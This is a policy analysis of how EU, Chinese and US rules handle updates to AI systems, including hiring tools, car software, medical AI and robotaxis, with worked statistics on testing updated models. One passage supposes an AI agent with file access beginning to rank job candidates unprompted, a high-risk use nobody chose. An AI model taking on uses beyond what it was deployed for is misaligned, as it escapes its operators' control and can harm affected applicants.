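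The hospital is probably the only party that knows which systems use data from the others, but it may not learn when a routine update changes what a score means. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. If the hospital connected the four products, the vendors may have no contract with one another. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to trace how an update affects other systems in the car, and a similar duty for hospitals and their vendors would help. The risk-score vendor would have to announce each recalibration, and the hospital would check the systems that use the score.

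### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

The Act treats changes to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, separately. These models have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare a modified one with. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use computing power as an indicator, and the modifier normally becomes the provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴.

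Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model a little further on its own data, uses far less compute than the threshold. A company can work out before training whether it will cross the threshold, which is an advantage. But compute doesn't measure how much the training changes the model's behavior. A small amount of training can weaken a model's safeguards, while a much larger amount might only improve its Finnish.

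A company that stays below the threshold can still fall under the high-risk rules, because those depend on the system's purpose. CERRE describes a firm that connects a general-purpose system to its own software, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The firm has not trained anything, but under Article 25 it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it gave the system a high-risk purpose.

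The purpose rule depends on someone having chosen a purpose. CERRE doubts that the rule suits AI agents, which can plan and use other software on their own. An agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job candidates as part of a broader task, even though no one deployed it for recruitment. An update that gives an assistant these abilities could therefore lead to high-risk uses that neither its provider nor its users chose, and the Act is unclear about who would be responsible.

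### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital hardware and software, shows how the Commission might answer some of these questions. It defines substantial modification with the same structure. A change after sale is substantial if it affects compliance with the law's essential requirements or changes the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. Reading this definition broadly could be harmful, because makers need to release security fixes quickly and a new assessment might delay them.

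The Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026, with 67 practical examples (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to CERRE, the earlier draft's approach depended on whether an update introduced new or increased risks that the original risk assessment had not anticipated. An update might do this by opening a new route for attackers, or by making a known kind of attack more likely or more damaging.

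According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance means that an update will not usually be substantial if it neither changes a product's purpose nor adds security risks. But the Commission amended one paragraph to explain that a security update can sometimes qualify. That makes sense in principle, because a patch might fix one flaw but create another, for example by sending users' data through a new online service. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group that had lobbied for changes to the draft, welcomed the result because it lowers the risk that routine security fixes will bring disproportionate burdens.

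According to the law's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), new features typically give attackers more to target, and it makes no difference whether a maker releases a feature separately or together with a security fix. A maker therefore cannot hide a risky feature inside a patch, and has a reason to release the patch by itself so that any assessment of the feature does not delay the fix.

The AI Act could use the same method, but its requirements are much broader. An engineer can often tell from the code whether a patch opens a new network connection, but finding out whether retraining has made a hiring tool less fair to older applicants takes statistical tests on many job applications.

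### Later dates and missing guidance

Companies have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. Obligations for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Arthur Cox, 2026), and those for AI in Section A products a year later. Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

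Lawmakers blamed late standards and late preparation by national governments for making compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that Parliament updates. Without an agreed measure of compliance, it is hard to judge whether a new version of a system affects it.

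The later dates also give companies a reason to avoid updates. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could use a hiring tool released in November 2027 indefinitely without its provider having to meet the high-risk requirements, as long as its design did not change significantly. If the provider then found that the tool was unfair to some applicants and redesigned it, the redesign could trigger all of those requirements, a much greater burden than repeating an assessment. The Act does not specify whether a "significant change" in design means the same as a substantial modification.

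Article 96 obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published even a draft. It has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and businesses had until 23 July to comment, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). In that draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission covers only classification and promises further guidelines on providers' duties. Any guidelines will be non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "affected" means.

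### How wide the definition should be

Critics of a wide definition of "substantial modification" argue that frequent updating is a normal part of maintaining AI. If every retraining might count, they say, companies will retrain less often and their systems will fall behind as the people and conditions they deal with change. CERRE, which makes this argument, recommends that routine changes generally stay outside the regime. In 2026, lawmakers accepted a similar complaint about the definition of "safety component". They found that the original wording risked extending the high-risk category too far, and they excluded AI that serves only convenience or efficiency.

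Supporters of the definition can argue that it requires little of a well-prepared provider. Planned changes are exempt, evidence on unaffected aspects remains valid, and in most Annex III areas the provider carries out the assessment itself. A careful vendor would test a retrained hiring tool for accuracy and bias anyway. Rejected applicants cannot know that the tool changed the week before they applied, so they depend on someone having checked it.

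The supporters have the better case where providers assess their own systems, but the critics do where a notified body must assess them, because the update may then wait for an outside reviewer. Under the Act's emergency procedure, a market surveillance authority may authorise a particular high-risk system for a limited period while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. But the authority must first conclude that the system meets the high-risk requirements, so the procedure may not save much time.

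Some parts of the rule may be too narrow. Neither the hospital's recalibrated risk score nor a year of small retrainings would necessarily trigger a new assessment. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the burden. The added burden could be modest if the provider kept its original tests and reran them once a year on the current version. The provider would also have to compare the results with those of the version it first assessed, because comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline.

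## Advance filing in China and agreed change plans for medical AI

The EU AI Act exempts changes that a provider planned in its first assessment, but the vendor of a hiring tool can write and apply that plan without an outside body reading it first. Authorities in China and the United States get involved earlier. China makes carmakers file every over-the-air update with two government bodies before release, and some updates also need a permit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can agree in advance to changes that a maker may later carry out without asking again.

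### China's four classes of update

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approves car models before sale, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees recalls. In February 2025 they issued a joint notice on connected cars with driver assistance and over-the-air updates.

The notice sorts updates by their effect on a car's "main technical parameters", the list of data MIIT uses to approve a model. It also added entries to that list on sensing and positioning, driving and parking assistance, the driver interface, emergency assistance and the update system itself. The ministries' explanation, printed in 中国电子报's *推动智能网联汽车产业持续健康发展* (2025), describes four classes of update.

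| Effect of the update | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| No change to the main technical parameters | File the update, then release it |
| Changes a main technical parameter | Get a change permit and file, then release |
| Involves automated driving functions | Get a permit under the rules for approving new models |
| Removes a defect | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

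The carmaker assigns the class based on its own impact assessment. In this respect the Chinese system resembles UN Regulation 156, but it covers more updates. A European carmaker can correct a fault in the music player without contacting anyone, while a Chinese one has to file the correction with both authorities. Filing is less demanding than prior approval, because the carmaker may go ahead once the filing is complete.

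A filing must state the purpose of the update, the result of the impact assessment, and the systems, functions and parameters that change. Each update also needs a unique identifier so that the authorities can trace it. The maker files through one online system for MIIT and another for SAMR. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a guide to the notice by the law firm CMS, found it unclear which platform SAMR meant.

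The maker of a new model must support its claims about functions and performance with test reports. If no national standard covers a test, MIIT accepts the maker's own report against its own specification. This was sensible in 2025, when China had no mandatory standard for driver assistance, but it meant the evidence for the newest functions came from the companies selling them.

### The software update standard

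The mandatory standard GB 44496-2024 governs a carmaker's update procedures and how the car behaves while an update installs. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to models newly seeking approval. In translation, SAMR's *General Technical Requirements for Software Update of Vehicles* (2024) closely follows Regulation 156, including its rules on management systems and failed installations.

The Chinese standard differs from the UN rule, Regulation 156, on a few points. Owners must confirm an over-the-air update before it starts, whereas the UN rule requires only that the maker inform them. The doors must open from the inside throughout the update. The maker must keep its records for at least ten years after production of the model ends. The standard also sets out vehicle tests, including one in which the tester deliberately makes an update fail and checks what state the car ends up in.

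The confirmation rule can reduce safety, since an owner can leave a dangerous fault in place by never pressing the button. A separate Chinese recommended standard on over-the-air recalls, GB/T 45493, partly addresses this problem. Under it, the maker may show a warning on the car's display if the owner has still not installed the fix after five notices.

### When an update is a recall, and what happens to urgent fixes

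SAMR's recall standard, *Requirements of implementation of motor vehicle products recall* (2025), has been in force since January 2026 and divides all over-the-air work into recalls and "technical services". In the translated text, an update that fixes a defect or an emissions hazard is a recall, and one that corrects a lesser problem is a technical service. A maker that wants to add a function or improve performance must first assess the risk, and if the assessment reveals a defect, the update becomes a recall.

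In China, the maker files a technical service within the five working days before release. For a recall, it files a plan within five working days of confirming the defect, and the details of the update within the five working days before the fix goes out. Unlike in the United States, a correction that the maker had mislabelled as an improvement would therefore still be on file, and an investigator could compare it with later complaints.

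The February 2025 notice has no expedited procedure for urgent fixes, but in their explanation the ministries treat the recall procedure as the flexible route for updates that makers urgently need to remove a defect. If the fix changes a main technical parameter, the maker must obtain a change permit before it resumes production. Read literally, this requirement applies only to production, so repairs to cars already on the road can proceed without the permit.

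The route is quick but expensive, because the maker has to declare a defect and stop selling the affected cars at once. This costs little for old models. In February 2026, NIO recalled 246,200 electric cars built between 2018 and January 2023 because their instrument and centre screens could go blank, and planned to fix them over the air, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). If a model is still on sale, having to stop sales gives the maker a strong reason to treat the fault as a shortcoming rather than a defect.

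SAMR has nevertheless used the recall system for weaknesses in driver assistance. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi EV recalls over 116,000 SU7 vehicles in China* describes a recall of 116,887 cars whose highway assistance might fail to recognise hazards or warn the driver in time in certain extreme situations. Every driver-assistance system can fail in some extreme situations, so the Chinese threshold for a defect may be as low as the American one.

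Chinese recall notices are better suited to software. Under the standard, makers may notify owners by registered letter, text message, app or, preferably, the car's own screen. The maker must also upload logs showing which cars installed the fix. If it then receives 50 valid complaints, or more than five per thousand cars, it must verify that the remedy works. This check would miss a rare fault that owners do not notice or report, but it does allow for the possibility that the fix itself is faulty.

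The notice also gives makers 48 hours to report a collision that occurs while driver assistance is in use, or 24 hours if it causes injury, death or serious public concern. Each quarter, makers must also report how far cars drove with the system on and how often it switched itself off because of a failure. The authorities could use those figures to see whether a system began to fail more often after a filed update.

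The fines for breaking these rules are small. CMS notes that the notice sets no penalties of its own, so older rules apply. A maker that fails to file required information or a recall plan, and then ignores an order to correct this, faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (at most about $28,000). A maker that refuses to cooperate with a defect investigation can be fined up to a million yuan and, in severe cases, lose its licence.

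### What the filing figures show

According to *两部门发文 加强智能网联汽车产品准入与召回管理* (李, 2025), SAMR had received 4,047 reports of over-the-air updates by the end of 2024, covering 486 million vehicle updates. That is an average of about 120,000 cars per report, with many cars counted several times. SAMR already required these filings for its recall work before the joint notice.

Few updates are recalls. Carmakers carried out 19 over-the-air recalls in 2024, covering 4.07 million vehicles, and 13 in 2025, covering 1.76 million. *汽车软件告别“先上线后打补丁”，新国标倒逼质量管控前移* (董, 2026) gives the 2025 figure and reports that vehicles recalled over the air made up about a quarter of all vehicles recalled that year. An industry count recorded 258 update releases in the first half of 2025 alone, so recalls were at most about one release in twenty.

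That count, by the software firm 艾拉比 and a trade magazine, is also relevant to whether the filing duty slows makers down. According to 汽车商业评论's *智能车的陷阱* (2026), carmakers issued 505 releases in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. The releases contained 5,717 changes, about a quarter of which concerned driving functions. ChinaEVHome's *China Sees 1,257 Vehicle OTA Feature Updates in December* (2026) reports that foreign joint-venture brands more than doubled their releases in 2025, though from a low base.

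The growth makes it hard to argue that filing has stifled updates, but filing may still delay them. The notice took effect during the first half of 2025, so makers may have held back releases while they learned the new procedure, which would make the growth to 2026 look larger. The figures also count trivial and important releases together. Neither authority appears to have published how many change permits MIIT refused or how long it took to decide the others, so nobody outside the ministries can tell whether safety fixes wait behind new features in the same queue.

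### A longer list of approved parameters

China's filing duty was written for updates, so applying it to every update is not scope creep. The permit requirement is more likely to expand, because it depends on a list of main technical parameters that regulators can lengthen without changing the rule on updates. The 2025 notice lengthened the list for driver assistance, and makers of models already on sale had until 1 June 2025 to supply the missing data.

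A mandatory Chinese standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect for new models on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for three kinds of system, from single-lane assistance to navigation-assisted driving, in which the car follows a route. According to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026), the standard forbids automated lane changes across solid lines and requires systems to lock drivers out for at least 30 minutes after repeated misuse. MIIT also plans to speed up a mandatory standard for automated driving. Some 61 million passenger cars in China had driver assistance by August 2026. Updates that change how driver-assistance systems handle lane changes will soon have to stay within a legal limit, which gives regulators a better reason to ask for evidence.

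In October 2026 four ministries and agencies proposed tougher testing of new vehicle models, including real-vehicle tests of driving software in ordinary and extreme conditions. Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026) reports that environmental trials would last at least a year and cover two winters. Applications from January 2027 would need extra technical parameters, and models already approved would have until July to supply them. The proposal targets new models, but if officials came to expect similar trials before granting a change permit, a driving update could take longer to approve than the model takes to go out of date.

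A stricter draft on updates has made less progress. In August 2025 the market regulator, 市场监管总局 (2025), proposed with MIIT to ban unfiled updates, the release of insufficiently tested software and the use of updates to hide defects. Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on strengthening recall, production consistency supervision, and standardised publicity* records that consultation closed that September, but no final version. Most of the draft repeats what the February notice already requires. The ban on under-tested software would be the main addition, and its effect would depend on who decides how much testing is enough.

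### The medical change plan and its three parts

Much earlier, the FDA had faced the question of how much testing is enough. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time it spends waiting for the maker's answers. The maker needs a new clearance for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily be such a change, so a maker that followed the rule might never retrain.

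The FDA's solution was the predetermined change control plan, which it proposed in a 2019 discussion paper. In 2020 it authorised an early plan for Caption Health's software, which guides users through heart ultrasound scans. Congress added such plans to the device law in December 2022, so a change made in line with an authorised plan needs no new submission. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 explains what a plan for AI software should contain.

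The plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. A general aim such as "improve the algorithm" is not specific enough. The description also states whether the changes will reach every user or only some hospitals, and whether they will happen automatically. The guidance recommends a limited number of changes that the maker can verify, and they must keep the device within its intended use.

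The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test each change against set pass marks, release the new version and inform users. The last part of the plan is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes might affect one another, and explains why the protocol would keep the device safe if the maker made all of them.

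The FDA reviews the three parts along with the device. Once it has authorised them, the maker applies the protocol, keeps the results in its quality records and releases the update. A modification that departs from the plan is subject to the ordinary rules, and a substantial change to the plan usually needs a new submission.

### An X-ray model retrained every year

Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. Its agreed change plan allows one retraining a year on new images from client hospitals. The model's structure, the type of X-ray and the patient group (adults) stay the same.

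The protocol reserves a test set that the engineers never use for training, with 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 2,000 that do not. The model must catch enough of the first group (its sensitivity) and correctly pass enough of the second (its specificity). To allow for chance, the pass marks apply to the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is approximately

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

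where p is the share the model gets right and n is the number of images. The lower end must be at least 90 per cent for sensitivity and 88 per cent for specificity.

After the first retraining, the model catches 93 per cent of collapsed lungs, and the formula gives a lower end of 91.4 per cent. Specificity is 91 per cent, with a lower end of 89.7 per cent. Both lower ends pass, so the company releases the new version and tells its customers. A year later, the next version catches 91.5 per cent, but the lower end is 89.8 per cent, below the required 90, so the company must keep the old version or train again.

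In the third year, several hospitals ask for a version that reads children's X-rays. The plan covers only adults, so the company needs the FDA's agreement for that change, even if the new version's results are excellent. It may continue its yearly retraining for adults in the meantime.

The plan needs a fixed minimum score. If each version could score one point below its predecessor, ten yearly updates could lower the score by ten points. Like the hiring tool's plan, it also needs separate limits for important groups, in this case groups of patients and types of scanner.

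### How many devices have plans

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, but it did not show which devices had change plans. Public summaries of the agency's decisions suggest that dozens did, a small minority. Uptake was bound to start low because most of the listed devices reached the market before the 2024 guidance.

Makers may also have had little retraining to plan for. In *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), Kevin Wu and colleagues found that fewer than 2 per cent of authorised AI devices reported an update by retraining on new data, while nearly a quarter reported new functions or marketing claims. The low retraining figure is equally consistent with the complaint that regulation discourages retraining and with makers seeing no commercial reason to retrain, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

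The same researchers tested models that detect collapsed lungs. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, performance fell by as much as 0.18 when a model was used on X-rays from a new hospital. Retraining on local images reversed the drop but made the models markedly worse at the original hospital. Under a change plan that required testing only on the newest images, the retrained models would have passed without anyone noticing that decline.

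Much less is known about what makers do once they have a plan. Makers record updates under a plan internally and don't have to file them publicly, so outsiders cannot readily count them or compare their failures with those of updates the FDA reviewed one by one. China's authorities receive a notice of every car update, and the FDA could ask for something similar without giving up the plan's main advantage.

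### Filing and planning compared

| | China's car updates | FDA change plans |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the update | The carmaker, for each release | The maker, against limits the FDA has already agreed |
| Evidence before release | Impact assessment and filing; a permit for changed parameters | Results that meet the plan's pass marks, kept on file |
| Unforeseen fix | Filing, or the recall route for a defect | Ordinary rules, with a new submission if the effect could be significant |

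The important difference is when the authority looks at the evidence. A Chinese carmaker classifies an update after it has built the software and with a launch date in mind. A device maker must commit to pass marks before it knows how the new version will score. This prevents it from quietly choosing an easier test, though it can still cheat or misread its results.

Advance filing in China handles unforeseen updates better than an agreed change plan does. A maker can release any update that leaves the approved parameters unchanged once it has filed it, while a change plan covers only the changes the maker expected. This limit matters less for some software fixes, because the FDA generally requires no new clearance for a patch that only strengthens security or restores the device to its cleared specification. If a correction reduces a risk to health, the maker normally reports it within ten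 working days of starting it. A new safety feature that alters a diagnosis may well have to wait for review.

### Could a driving model have a change plan?

Agreed change plans would appeal to carmakers because Regulation 185 leaves open whether each retraining of an automated driving system needs an extension of its approval. A plan could settle this for each system in advance. The authority would agree to monthly retraining on fleet data, as long as the sensors, roads and speeds stayed the same and every version passed an agreed set of tests. Expanding the system to city streets would still need approval.

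A change plan can therefore work without listing what a retrained model will do differently, which nobody can do for the X-ray model either. The plan describes the method of change and the conditions of use, and relies on tests to limit the effects. It could even cover fixes for faults that nobody has found yet. For example, Rivian's correction of June 2025 would fit a plan that allowed retraining to correct recognition errors.

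The analogy is weaker when it comes to testing. The X-ray software answers one question, and doctors can later establish the right answer. A driving model makes a continuous series of decisions, and other road users react to them. Ten road layouts, six combinations of weather and light, and forty kinds of encounter already make 2,400 situations to set limits for. If a new version were exactly as good as the old one, but chance alone made it fail each test one time in a hundred, it would fail about 24 tests on every release. With twenty limits, as an X-ray plan might have, it would usually pass them all.

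The authority would have to tolerate some failures, repeat the failed tests or group situations together. Grouping is the most practical option, but the resulting averages can hide a dangerous weakness. The list of situations would still be incomplete, so a plan would have caught Waymo's school-bus fault only if someone had thought to include that scene with the right details.

A change plan for driving software would therefore need more safeguards after release than one for medical software. Radiologists still read the X-rays that the software fails to flag, although later, while a robotaxi has nobody to correct it. The authority could make staged release part of the protocol, along with limits on near misses or traffic violations that, if exceeded, would require the maker to restore the previous version. It could also require a short filing for each update, as China does, so that investigators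 know which version a car was running.

An agreed change plan would work best for driver assistance and for separate parts of a driving system, such as traffic light recognition, where testers can say what the right answer was. It would work least well for an end-to-end model, because even if the maker honestly promised to follow the agreed method, the authority would have little reason to believe that the agreed tests cover what the next version might do.

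## What evidence can show that an updated driving model is safe

A change plan is limited by its tests, which cannot cover every situation a car might meet. Before release, a reviewer can check how a new version behaves in scenes that engineers have recorded or imagined. Its behaviour in other situations becomes clear only on the road. For the rarest and most serious crashes, that can take longer than companies keep a version in use.

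### Replay and simulation

The cheapest check is to run the new software on recordings of difficult scenes that earlier versions encountered. Engineers call rerunning old tests after a change regression testing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo collected such scenes. When a safety driver took over from the software, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise and kept the scene to test later versions.

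Recorded traffic does not react to the car, though. If the new model brakes earlier than the old one did, the van behind it in the recording keeps coming at its original speed, and the test shows a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. Waymo therefore considers plain replay insufficient and relies on closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to the car. The result then depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave, which recordings can't fully establish because each contains only one outcome. To get two outcomes for the same scene, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) had to run it repeatedly in a simulator, varying the car's actions.

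A retrained model may also pass a scene that its predecessor failed and then fail a near copy of it. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a method that extracts the cause of a known failure, such as a late reaction to a half-hidden car, and generates variations that keep the cause but change the details. After an update, engineers rerun all the variations to see whether the fault has gone or only weakened. The method needs a known failure, so it doesn't help with new kinds of fault.

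These collections take time to run. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) considered two updates to a car's adaptive cruise control and three to its lane keeping. (A CPS, or cyber-physical system, is a machine controlled by software.) Each function could be running its original software or any of its updates, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, 11 of them new. The full suite of 224 tests took 59 hours to simulate, so testing all 11 one after another would take 649 hours, or 27 days. A company can run simulations in parallel, and it can start with the tests most likely to fail, as the study does. Changing the order leaves nothing untested if the company eventually runs every test. If it stops early to meet a release date, it skips the tests that engineers thought least likely to fail.

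### What only a real car can show

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing specialists at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees thought a simulator could be good enough for testing how a car plans and steers but unsuitable for testing how it perceives its surroundings, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are expensive to reproduce. One reported that a model may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to fit the car's computer, so tests of the development copy alone may not show how the installed model behaves.

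A track test uses real sensors and brakes, and testers can repeat a manoeuvre as often as they like. But they can stage only a few scenes, all of which they choose themselves. The track may be most useful as a check on the simulator. Before starting driverless service in new conditions, Waymo compared simulated results with track results from the same software, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). If the two agree, the simulator is more credible on the many scenes that testers can't stage.

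Some faults escape both methods. Interviewees told Song and colleagues about critical failures that occurred only occasionally and would not recur under the same conditions. The interviewees knew of no general remedy.

### Running the new model silently

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new model runs in cars on real roads but does not drive them. It receives live sensor data and records what it would have done while the old model stays in control, so its mistakes hurt nobody. With driver assistance, engineers can compare the new model with a human driver instead, as *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes. They then examine the moments when the new model disagreed with the old model or the human driver.

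The best evidence for this extra step comes from robots. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to robots' AI components first in isolation and then silently in live conditions. Silent running found an average of 17 cases of drifting behaviour and 8 of unstable retrying per experimental run that the isolated tests had missed. The isolated tests found most of the stalls, so neither method could replace the other.

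The limitation is that the new model's decisions don't affect what the car does. When the two models first disagree, the car follows the old one, and from then on it is in situations the new model would not have led it into. It is also hard to judge which model was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. To find out, an analyst has to simulate the car not braking, and the result is then open to the same doubts as any other simulation.

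Silent running also covers only the season in which it is done. Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault, and any silent test in the weeks before it would have fallen mostly in the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road.

### How a better average can hide new faults

Suppose a company tests the old and new versions of a model on the same 10,000 recorded scenes. The old version makes 200 errors and the new one makes 150, a reduction of a quarter. Comparing the results scene by scene would also show which errors the update fixed and whether it introduced new ones.

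| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 |

The new version has corrected 110 errors and introduced 60. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a reviewer who saw only the totals would rightly conclude that the new version is better on average. But suppose that 40 of the scenes show a stopped school bus, and that the old version got one of them wrong while the new one gets 13 wrong. The error rate in those scenes has risen from 2.5 to 32.5 per cent, and the totals don't show it. Counting errors also gives a clumsy lane change the same weight as failing to detect a child.

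The obvious remedy is to make the company list the 60 new errors by type of scene. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) distinguishes the average risk that a technology poses to society from the risk in a single scene, and holds that developers must consider both. Waymo does something similar, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), a paper by its own staff, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues. The paper sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. One requires minimum scores in each group of collision scenarios, another does the same for traffic rules, and a third compares predicted crash rates with those of earlier releases.

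The groups must be narrow, though, because the 13 errors may disappear again in a large group of "stopped vehicles".

A fleet's overall crash rate can hide a weakness in the same way. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports an American insurers' research institute's finding that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Yet within four months Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

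### Three divided by the miles

A company might hope to settle the matter by driving. Let r be the true rate of some event per mile, such as a serious crash, and suppose that the new version drives n miles without one. If the rate is constant and the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

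e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A fleet must drive about 30 million miles without an event to rule out an event rate above one per 10 million miles. At 5 million miles a week, that takes six weeks, longer than a monthly release cycle. If one event occurs, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, so the fleet needs 47 million miles, or more than nine weeks.

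Waymo's driverless total in five American cities rose from about 221 million miles at the end of March 2026 to about 271 million at the end of June, an average of 3.9 million a week. At that pace, the fleet takes nearly eight weeks to drive 30 million miles. Waymo describes its software releases only as "regular", but Tesla's supervised software changed about once a month in the spring of 2026. A Waymo version that lasted a month would drive about 17 million miles, and a clean record over that distance would rule out only rates above one per 5.6 million miles. Tesla's customers cover such distances much faster, but they supervise the software, so their record shows how the car and driver perform together.

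It is much harder to show that an update is safe when it comes to the worst crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries over the 271 million miles than average human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about three such crashes, or one in 90 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version had not doubled this rate, Waymo would need to drive it for 135 million miles, or about eight months, without a single such crash.

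Crashes that set off an airbag are more common. The same figures imply about one every 3.5 million miles, or roughly five a month. If Waymo treated ten in a month as an alarm, it would have a false alarm about once every three years. It would catch a doubling of the rate about half the time, which is useful but not reassuring.

Even these calculations overstate the evidence, because successive miles are not really independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that they are. Millions of miles on the same streets provide less information than the total suggests, and little about other roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) made the point about other roads in discussing Waymo, whose cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

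Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, also concluded that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. They proposed combining it with prior knowledge, so that a company with good reasons to expect a safe design would need fewer miles. For an update, the most obvious prior knowledge is the previous version's record.

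### When the old version's record still counts

On the strictest view, set out in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a claim about reliability only if the same version of the software drove them. A statistical model may sometimes justify counting miles from an earlier version, but probably not for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed inside them. Read literally, this means that most of Waymo's 271 million miles are evidence only about software it no longer uses.

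*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works out a compromise for a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make, that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000.

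After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent. In this example, the 1,000 old winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 new summer ones would. More winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how far it can raise confidence.

The 90 per cent confidence is harder to justify for an update. The belief that summer is no worse than winter rests on a count of difficult conditions, which made up 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones. Nobody has a similar count for a retrained model, and the company can't assume that the new version is no worse than the old, because that is what it is trying to establish. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

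Evidence about separate parts of the system is easier to reuse after an update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that if an updated component keeps its interface contract, which specifies what it must deliver to the rest of the system, the company may need to re-examine only that component. If the boundary between components moves, several claims that depend on it may no longer hold. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) sets out a procedure for tracing such effects through a safety case. The engineer first works down through the case, correcting claims that refer to outdated designs and checking that each argument still holds, then works back up from the evidence, marking what can still support the claims above it.

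Under this method, Waymo's braking-distance tests would still have counted after the August 2025 change to its prediction software. Its evidence about school buses should not have, but an engineer could easily have kept it because the predictions presumably reached the planning software in the same format as before. The interface would have looked unchanged, even though the prediction software could now label a car stopped for a bus differently.

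Even evidence that a simulator is realistic can become outdated when a driving model is updated, because the retrained model may be sensitive to a flaw in the simulated images that didn't affect the old one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) recommends finding out which claims an update affects and repeating only those real-world comparisons. It also calls for experiments to measure what such selective retesting misses. Until someone runs them, relying on selective retesting partly means trusting that it doesn't miss anything important.

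### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

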